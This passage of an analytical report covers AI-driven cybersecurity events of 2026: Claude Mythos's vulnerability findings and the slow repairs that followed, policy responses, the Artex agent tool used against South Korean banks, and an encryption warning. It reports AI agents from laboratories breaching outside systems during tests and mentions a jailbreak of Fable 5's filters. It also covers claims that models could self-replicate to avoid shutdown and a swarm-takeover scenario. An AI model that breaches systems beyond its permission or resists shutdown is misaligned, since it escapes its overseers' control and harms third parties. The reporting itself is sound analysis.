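| Developers had repaired | 97 | 75 |

Of the 1,752 flaws that people checked, 1,587 were real, and 1,094 still rated high or critical. The model usually identified real flaws but often overrated their severity. Anthropic projected from these rates that it had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which is reasonable if the checked flaws were typical of the rest.

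Repair was much slower than discovery. Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, but 455 of the 530 reported flaws were still open, so that average presumably covers only the ones developers repaired quickly.

The company offered three explanations: most of the 90-day periods had not run out, some developers repair flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. The first stopped applying over the summer. By September, the model had produced more than 26,000 findings, of which Anthropic had reported about 10% and developers had repaired less than 1%, according to ThreatCluster's *Claude Mythos Unleashes Vulnerability Discovery Bottleneck*, a summary of a Dark Reading article. Even if all of those repairs, fewer than about 260, were to flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, more than four-fifths of that batch had no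 recorded repair after 90 days. Developers may have repaired some of the rest without announcing it, but nobody knows how many.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) had reported this problem within a week of the announcement in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, in which an industry veteran said that the difficulty was fixing flaws, not finding them. Much of the other coverage was about how well the model could find flaws. By the accuracy test, that coverage was roughly right about the size of the technical advance but misleading about the kind of problem defenders would face.

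Some developers asked Anthropic to slow its reporting of flaws. They were already receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written bug reports from others. *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes how some programmes that pay for bug reports have closed or banned AI-written ones. One of the largest had been on hold since March, so Mythos did not start the closures. But Anthropic did pass on 1,129 flaws that no human had checked, though it says it skipped the check at the developers' request.

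Anthropic gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations, about as much as companies spent on neglected open-source projects after Heartbleed in 2014. It also committed $100 million in credits for using Claude Mythos. Partners can use the credits to find flaws and write repairs, but volunteers who have to test a repair before sending it to millions of users mainly need time.

Finding a flaw without repairing it does no immediate harm if the finder keeps it secret, since the flaw was there already. But a large store of unrepaired flaws is worth stealing, and access to Mythos was less restricted than Anthropic intended. Two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg reported that a few people in a private online chat group had gained access to the model on the day it was announced.

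### Who benefited, and from what

The clearest benefits came from access to the model. Besides Mozilla's repairs, the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Glasswing's roughly 50 partners together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a little over a month. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, issued a release with more than five times the usual number of fixes. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, so their repair record may be much better than that of open-source projects or only somewhat better.

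Publicity seems to have led to a second group of repairs. Anthropic says that Glasswing prompted many organisations without access to scan their own software with ordinary models. In three weeks, customers of its new product Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to repair more than 2,100 flaws, over 20 times the number of confirmed open-source repairs at the time. Anthropic attributed the difference to companies repairing their own code with their own staff. If so, a firm excluded from Glasswing could have had much of the benefit by assigning people to the work. The figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and some of those customers would have made the repairs anyway, but alarm seems to have pushed firms into a useful general defence.

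Other spending was a response to the headlines themselves. The security company Synack began selling a "Glasswing-Readiness Assessment", which uses AI to look for ways into a customer's systems. The test may well be useful, but Synack chose a name that uses the news to sell it. Nobody has published how much firms spent on products like this, or what they gave up to pay for them.

The advice that came with the warnings was mostly sound. Both Anthropic and the AI Security Institute told organisations to install updates promptly, control access strictly and keep good logs. These measures were worth taking before Mythos existed, and they help a small firm as much as a large one, provided it has somebody to carry them out.

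Small organisations had little direct access to Mythos. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said on 1 May that banks of all sizes were worried about access, and at the end of the month Bailey said that British banks still had not resolved the issue. The French company Mistral began developing a model for European banks without access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members on 2 June, including power, water and healthcare organisations in more than 15 countries. Most of the new members were large or supplied many other organisations.

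Everybody else benefited indirectly, as small businesses did from fixes for the Year 2000 bug. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, a small bank that uses the browser gets the fix with its next update. But the bank also has more updates to install, and attackers can study each one to find the flaws in older versions. A bank that installs updates slowly could end up less safe than before.

### What regulators asked of banks

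Public accounts of the April meetings mention warnings and questions but no orders. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were taking precautions. In her May speech, Bowman called the meeting "extremely beneficial" and said regulators would keep considering how to supervise such risks, which suggests that the Federal Reserve had not yet decided on new requirements. Banks already had to hold some capital against losses from cyberattacks.

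A regulator's warnings can influence banks even without a rule. Thomas Vartanian, who directs a centre on financial technology and cybersecurity, told Kutler and Weldon that banks would have to work out whether the law now required them to use a tool like Mythos to show they had taken enough care. A bank's lawyers might recommend buying such a tool for that reason alone, whatever the bank's engineers thought of it.

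Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a legal commentary, notes that officials privately briefed the heads of five banks. Starting with them was reasonable because the banks' failure would do the most damage to the financial system, but other banks had to rely on news reports until their own regulators contacted them. Anthropic later allowed its partners to share their findings more widely, including with regulators, according to Techzine.

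Reuters reported that by mid-May, bank technology staff were repairing scores of weaknesses at large and small institutions. Some of those repairs came from using Mythos and others from the general alarm, but no public record shows which were which. At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The thief had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls, methods that don't require a new software flaw.

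### How US policy changed

The Trump administration had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety and opposed new rules for AI companies, but by early May it was considering controls on the release of new models. Later that month, the president nearly signed an executive order on AI security but backed away after industry lobbying, according to Cimpanu.

The government then acted much more abruptly. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted users, but had filters that sent risky requests to a weaker model. Three days later the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not comply without switching both off for everyone. Masnick (2026), of the technology blog Techdirt, reports that a jailbreak prompted the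 ban and that the government learned of the jailbreak from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors.

The immediate cause of the order was therefore the jailbreak, which was specific evidence about a product already on sale. News coverage probably made the order easier for an administration that had spent two months hearing about the model. The order was still a blunt response. It restricted a foreign engineer repairing software as much as a foreign criminal, and American defenders lost the models too, though they kept Anthropic's older models, which limited the harm.

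On 26 June the government let some trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the rest of the restriction four days later, on conditions it had negotiated with Anthropic, and access began to return on 1 July. By then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to let a government centre review their models, and officials were pressing Meta to do the same. OpenAI also waited for government clearance before giving a limited group access to GPT-5.6 Sol. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". Testing before release protects more broadly than the June order because it can catch problems in any company's model before customers depend on it.

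### How long the head start lasted

Glasswing was supposed to give defenders time. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months, but at least one rival was already close. The AI Security Institute had estimated in February that AI's hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in mid-May the institute found both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 well ahead of its forecast.

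Mythos still led, with a newer version of the preview completing the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it did better than GPT-5.5. By July, some people said that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled Fable 5, though this was a general comparison, not a test of hacking.

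The head start lasted about five weeks if it ended when testers found a rival model close behind, and nine weeks if it ended when Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale. Both are shorter than the 90 days the industry normally allows for fixing one flaw. Mozilla and Cloudflare could do a lot in that time because they had staff to assign, but most volunteer projects could not. After Fable 5 went on sale, its filters were the main thing keeping the public from using the same abilities.

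Anthropic released further versions of both models in September and November. On 6 October it replaced the Glasswing arrangement with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. Two days later it began offering free scans to open-source projects that ask for them. The model writes and sends the reports without a human check. Anthropic defends this by saying that the quality of the reports has improved greatly since the start of the year.

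## Attacks and alarm in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, criminals who wanted AI agents to break into a company could download a free program that gave ordinary models hacking tools, and did not need a restricted model such as Claude Mythos. Somebody used one of these programs against South Korean banks, and security companies soon found other people using it around the world. In the same months, AI laboratories admitted that their models had entered outside systems during tests, and a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone. Readers often encountered these events as a single story about AI getting out of control.

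The remedies differ, though. Banks can protect themselves against criminals by repairing software and checking logins. The laboratory that runs a test is responsible for keeping it off the open internet. A warning of human extinction raises the much larger question of whether companies should keep building more powerful models.

### Laboratory accidents and extinction warnings

About 700 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face in July. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed break-ins by their own models. No thief directed these agents. The incidents are good evidence of what current models can do and of how poorly the companies contained them, but they don't show how many criminals use AI.

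Sinha writes in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026) that fears about AI safety take over public debate at least once a year. Sinha traces September's alarm to the Hugging Face attack and to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within six to 12 months a swarm similar to the one in the laboratory incident could build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of "taking over the entire internet".

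Brenner (2026) reports in *AI Security Risks* that Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Amodei's swarm scenario "a thought experiment masquerading as an evidence-based warning". Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how one swarm could seize and keep control of so many different systems while network monitoring, security software and the police all failed to stop it. Brenner agrees with Martin but still treats the July attack as serious, and worries that the exaggeration gives opponents an easy reason to dismiss the whole subject.

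Coxon told CBS News that people could not unplug a frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) contrasts this with a reply from Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, who said that the most capable models run only on machines that "are functionally supercomputers". His answer is strong for the largest models but less reassuring about smaller ones that anyone can download, which criminals were already using.

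Some security professionals thought the debate was getting in the way of their work. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne told Johnson that people were using cybersecurity "as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments" when businesses should have been strengthening their systems. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) blamed reporters for treating Coxon as a brave whistleblower when he had spent only four months at Anthropic and offered no evidence. The lack of evidence is the stronger objection, because someone who has worked at a company for only a few months can still be right about it.

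### The South Korean bank attacks

The break-ins at South Korean financial firms came to light on 30 September. A week later, Smalley's *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026) reported at least seven victims and called the break-ins the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. By 14 October the country's Financial Services Commission had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records, according to Park's *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026). The victims included four commercial banks, four savings banks, lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency businesses.

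Shinhan Bank said the attack affected about 25,000 customers, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89. The hackers obtained names, phone numbers, incomes, loan limits and national identity numbers. Regulators had found no evidence that they obtained account or card numbers, but the stolen information could help telephone fraudsters.

The evidence that the attacker used AI is better than for most of the claims made in 2025. The security vendor CrowdStrike found computers the attacker had used and described them in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). Its researchers concluded that the attacker ran the free tool Artex mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and used two other models through Claude Code. They had seen some of the attacker's prompts, whereas the MIT paper on ransomware had simply labelled whole gangs as AI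 users.

It is less clear that the same person or tool was behind every break-in. President Lee Jae Myung said on 6 October that "signs have emerged" of AI agents in at least some of the attacks. A week later, the commission was still calling the attacks "suspected" AI cases and had not established whether one group carried them all out.

The attacker's identity was even less certain. In one Claude Code session, the attacker asked for help with the CV of a 26-year-old security researcher in the Chinese province of Guangdong. Lee (2026) notes in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the attacker had first entered a birth date that would make this person 19. Although the CV may have been invented or belonged to somebody else, it led to a subheading about a "China-based suspect".

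Regulators also inspected 555 financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130. Common ones were missing updates, systems that their makers no longer supported, weak login checks on outward-facing systems and no network monitoring at night. The commission's secretary general, Shin Jin-chang, called this "deeply troubling" after repeated warnings, including some after a huge breach at Lotte Card in 2025. The inspection did not establish that the hackers used these gaps. But nearly a quarter of the inspected firms were failing at basic maintenance, which would have made any intruder's work easier, with or without AI.

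### Hacking tools that anyone can download

Artex is software that surrounds a language model and lets it act. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike compared the model to an engine and a program like Artex to the rest of the car. The user supplies a target and a goal, and a group of AI agents makes a plan, tries it and changes it when something fails. Companies pay for similar tests of their own defences, so such a tool has a lawful use.

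The developer, whom the *Wall Street Journal* identified as the Chinese security engineer Li Puhua, put Artex on the code-sharing site GitHub in the summer. On 8 October, after the bank attacks, he denied responsibility for crimes others committed with Artex, and he later took it down. By then others had copied and translated it, and a paid version was available, as Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*.

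An internet scan between June and 24 November found 8,427 Artex control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the tool was taken down, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). Publicity about the bank attacks may have advertised Artex, as earlier publicity had advertised WormGPT in 2023, although Artex, unlike WormGPT, worked. But the scan also counted panels run by researchers and by companies testing their own security. Many of them presumably installed Artex because they had read about the attacks, so the figure cannot show how many new criminals the coverage attracted.

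Sabin (2026), in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, also describes Cairn, a second free tool. The available counts of attacks with such tools measure different things:

| Who counted | Period in 2026 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 11 days in October | One group's attempts on more than 200 organisations |
| Palo Alto Networks | August and September | 25 operations against at least 19 organisations |
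| Researchers who spoke to Reuters | From 25 September | Attempts on more than 1,200 websites, which breached about 100 companies |
| Check Point | One campaign | 292 targets |
| FBI | One campaign | Attempts to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' cloud systems |

Adding these figures up would give a large but meaningless total, because most are for targets and an attempt can fail. The Reuters case is the most informative because it covers both attempts and successes, with about one attempt in 12 succeeding. Forlini (2026) recounts in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that the victims included the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins, and that the hacker spent about $5,000 on AI models, or roughly $50 per company breached.

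That price is the closest any of these cases comes to a measurement of uplift, though it leaves out the hacker's own time and any other equipment. Nobody has worked out what a skilled person with older automated tools would have gained from the same list of targets. Some criminals pay even less. Amazon found hackers using Artex to steal access to AI models, which they then used to run more attacks at someone else's expense.

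In Check Point's case, the attacker sent no instructions after the initial setup, while the agents exchanged more than 400,000 messages. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) adds that the agents still made mistakes and that experts thought good security practice was enough to stop them. The attack comes close to the fully automated kind that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had called unlikely before 2027, although that forecast was about advanced attacks and would not cover a clumsy one against a neglected website.

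Hughes and colleagues' forum data, which ended on 10 July, had shown no trade in AI tools for running attacks. Artex arrived within weeks, but it was free, so criminals had little reason to trade it.

Large numbers of victims don't prove that AI was involved. In November an unknown group put malicious code on about 178 major websites, including CNN's and Zoom's, in less than a day by breaking into one service that all the sites used. Sabin found no sign of AI in that attack, though it reached more organisations in a day than the $5,000 campaign breached in weeks.

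### The Binance theft

In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism covered Binance's own investigation the same month, which described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

A headline could fairly call this a theft involving AI, but the AI belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacking of Binance's AI tool was the only new part of the crime and that the other steps needed no AI.

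The distinction affects both the statistics and the defence. If a database counted the Binance theft as AI-enabled crime, that one entry would be about seven times the losses Americans reported from AI-enabled fraud in all of 2025. Readers would probably conclude that criminals had become far better at using AI. A company that reached that conclusion might buy software to detect AI-written attacks, when it should instead limit what its own AI tools can access and check who can give them instructions.

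The theft gives some support to Ben Collier's warning in May about companies that adopt poorly secured AI. But it is one case, and the account comes mainly from the victim, which had reason to make the thieves sound formidable.

### Faster attacks or better ones?

Selena Larson, a researcher at the email security company Proofpoint, told a conference in Dublin on 11 November that the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better at hacking was "marketing nonsense". Coker (2026) reports her examples in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*. One fraud group that used to imitate American government agencies skilfully had got worse since it started using AI. Its emails no longer matched their subject lines or attachments, and some arrived blank. Other criminals used AI to write malicious programs that did not run, or attacked browsers so noisily that defenders noticed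 at once.

Larson's scepticism carries some weight because her employer would gain from frightening people about AI-written email. But Proofpoint is best placed to see email attacks, and Artex mostly threatens internet-facing systems. Her examples may also be unrepresentative, because AI-written messages are easy to recognise when they are blank or garbled but not when they are well written.

Some experts who see a real change have no security product to sell. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Forlini that the tools had "gotten meaningfully better" over the past year or so, because models had improved at programming and could now operate other software. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, said that agents working day and night for a fraction of a human's cost "fundamentally changes the economics of exploitation".

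Vendors reported a surge too. Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks told Sabin that his company was seeing "more active attacks than ever", and John Hultquist of Google said firms that help hacked companies were so busy that some were turning victims away. On 16 November, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) made a broader claim on a page that also promoted its AI defence product. A shortage of emergency help is quite good evidence that attacks have increased, but it doesn't show how many used AI.

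The two camps agree more than their headlines suggest. Larson accepts that AI makes attacks faster and easier to repeat. Meyers, whose company has published some of the most alarming figures, told ABC News that the agents had not come up with new types of flaw and that "we know how to defend against this stuff". He thinks the change is that someone with criminal intent no longer needs skill to carry out an attack.

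They differ over whether speed changes what defenders must do. Larson expects defence to "remain the same". Larson is right about the measures themselves, but some firms carry them out too slowly. The FBI found that some intruders using Artex went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. A bank that watches its network only during office hours, as some of the Korean firms apparently did, could lose its customers' data on a Friday night and find out on Monday. Hultquist similarly said that noisy attacks are easier to detect but may still succeed if the thief gets the data out first.

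### Testing Lawson's charges

In October 2026, Sean Lawson, who had criticised "cyber-doom" rhetoric in 2013, published *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*. It examines a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus headlined "Breaking news: U.S. banks are taking hits from AI agents". Lawson accuses Marcus of conflation (treating different threats as one), strategic ambiguity (wording vague enough for readers to fill in the frightening part themselves) and appropriation (using the fear caused by one kind of event to raise concern about another).

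According to Lawson, Marcus listed AI agents getting into bank accounts, attacks in Japan that may have used Chinese models, a Latin American "Cybercartel", deepfakes and disinformation. Marcus was arguing that regulation should cover more than the most advanced models, and a varied list of harms can support that argument if AI played a part in each. The charge of conflation would be fair if the list were meant to help anyone choose a defence, because no single defence would protect a bank against all of these threats.

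The weakest item was an 11 October attack on the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets, which Marcus wrote "may have been facilitated by agents". He linked to its Wikipedia article, which did not mention AI agents when Lawson checked it. Experts told Politico that the hackers most likely used traditional methods on devices needlessly open to the internet. Without a reason to suspect agents, "may have been" could apply to any cyberattack, so both of Lawson's other charges hold here.

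Lawson found the same thing in an Associated Press story, which reported that AI's role in the French attack was unclear, then quoted Chandrasekaran on the growing number of AI-assisted incidents. Chandrasekaran also suggested that an AI laboratory's experiment might have caused the attack. He had some basis for this, because OpenAI had accidentally breached an Australian health department's website the month before. But nothing connected that accident to the attack in France.

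Lawson is less convincing about what he calls determinism, the habit of saying what "will" happen. Chandrasekaran told the Associated Press that people should expect more AI-assisted attacks. Anyone can check that forecast, and the FBI's findings in the following weeks supported it.

Lawson's *The Day After 2* (2026) discusses an Axios report that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe and "racing to educate members of Congress". The companies expected the catastrophe within six to 12 months, most likely as a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Lawson compares the rehearsals with an exercise that the RAND Corporation published in 1996, in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the United States was at war with Iran, and cyberattacks had been the least effective of Iran's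 responses.

He accepts that planning for disasters is sensible, but objects that companies use the scenarios to influence Congress and that reporters then treat a scenario's existence as evidence for the threat. The Iranian comparison supports him on attacks that cripple a country, but it has little bearing on theft, which was criminals' main use of Artex. The companies' prediction, unlike the old warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", has a date, so people will know by October 2027 whether it came true.

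Reporters had ample opportunity in mid-November to make the mistakes Lawson describes. The FBI issued its first Artex alert on Friday 13 November. Within a few days, Microsoft's email service, several large American banks and the National Security Agency had failures, and a fault stopped flights across the United States. Stanton (2026) wrote in *What is ARTEX?* that no evidence linked any of the outages to the tool. Sabin made the same point under the heading "Reality check", but halfway down an article with "terrifying" in its headline.

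### A warning about encryption

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. The statement named no algorithms and gave no methods. The companies wrote that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

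Outsiders could therefore check very little, but there were reasons to believe the claim. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also brought forward their own adoption of the newer standards to the first half of 2027. Changing a company's encryption in a hurry is expensive, and a firm that only wanted publicity could have issued a press release without doing it.

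Bitcoin's price fell sharply. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026) cited the Financial Times' finding that RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance, was still intact. That was good news for banks, but Bitcoin protects its owners' coins with different mathematics, so traders had to guess whether the weakness affected them. Selling may have been reasonable, since even a small chance that thieves could forge an owner's signature would make the coins worth much less.

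Naming the affected algorithms would have ended much of the guessing and helped companies decide which systems to replace first. It would also have shown every capable attacker where to look, when several rivals had models that might repeat the discovery. Publishing Heartbleed made sense because a fix was ready the same day. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, so the case for withholding the names was stronger here. The statement also gave people who could not see the details something practical to do in the meantime.

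### What the alarm bought

The earlier move to new encryption is probably the most useful result, although press coverage did not start it. On 2 December, three days before the public statement, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the change. As with Mythos in April, officials received a private warning first. Organisations already needed to make the change because a large enough quantum computer would break the older methods, so the alarm added only the expense of hurrying.

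The FBI's notice of 5 December gave defenders 102 internet addresses and other traces of Artex that they could use, as Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. Anthropic had published no such details with its espionage report a year earlier. However, lists like this go out of date quickly, and Korean police found that most of the 28 addresses they had identified served only to hide the attacker's tracks. The notice also named no victims and gave no count of incidents, so readers could not judge how common the attacks were.

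The FBI recommended that companies automatically isolate hacked machines and have a person check payments before money leaves the company. Both defences also work against human intruders and older kinds of fraud.

South Korea's response was more mixed. Parliament summoned the heads of five large banks for questioning, and the lawmaker Park Sang-hyuk wanted them to commit to spending more on security. The Financial Services Commission planned to make chief executives and boards more accountable. If these plans lead banks to repair old systems, the attacks will have prompted work that the Lotte Card breach did not.

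The commission was also considering looser rules on network separation, which keep banks' internal systems apart from the internet. The current rules make it hard for banks to use outside AI services, and the commission's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, argued that there was "no choice but to use AI" against AI attacks. Officials had been discussing the change since June, so the attacks only added pressure. AI could help banks find their flaws faster. But separation protects against many kinds of attack, and a bank that relaxes it before fixing its login checks could become easier to rob.

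The Chinese AI developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the precaution removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough skill and computing power could try to train the missing knowledge back in.

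Moonshot wanted to limit misuse, but the Korean attacks probably did not prompt the change, because they became public only three weeks before the release and a company has to choose its training material well before that. Removing such material can also hurt defenders. During the July attack, Hugging Face asked a closed American model for help, but the model's safeguards made it refuse, so the company used an open Chinese model instead.

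The extinction debate shaped how politicians in Washington argued about AI. Brenner describes House Democrats demanding urgent action and Republican leaders warning against losing the AI race to China. Neither position would do much to help companies with unpatched software.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan proposed another approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to transform society and keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. They call for reforming institutions and describe societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

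Evidence from the autumn mostly supports them. A bank that installs updates, watches its network at night and can restore its records is better off whether the intruder is a thief using Artex, a laboratory's runaway test or a person working by hand, so it does not have to decide which of the season's warnings to believe. The Korean inspections also suggest that "neglect" is the right word, since 130 firms had left basic work undone after years of reminders.

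Their argument also has a difficulty, because if organisations change slowly, they will also be slow to improve their defences, while a lone criminal can download a new tool in an afternoon. Resilience is then the best investment for a firm that can build it in time. Small firms may need others to provide it, through software that updates itself and suppliers who fix flaws before their customers hear of them. Restrictions on the tools and models could give firms some of that time. Removing Artex from GitHub gave them very little, because copies were already circulating.
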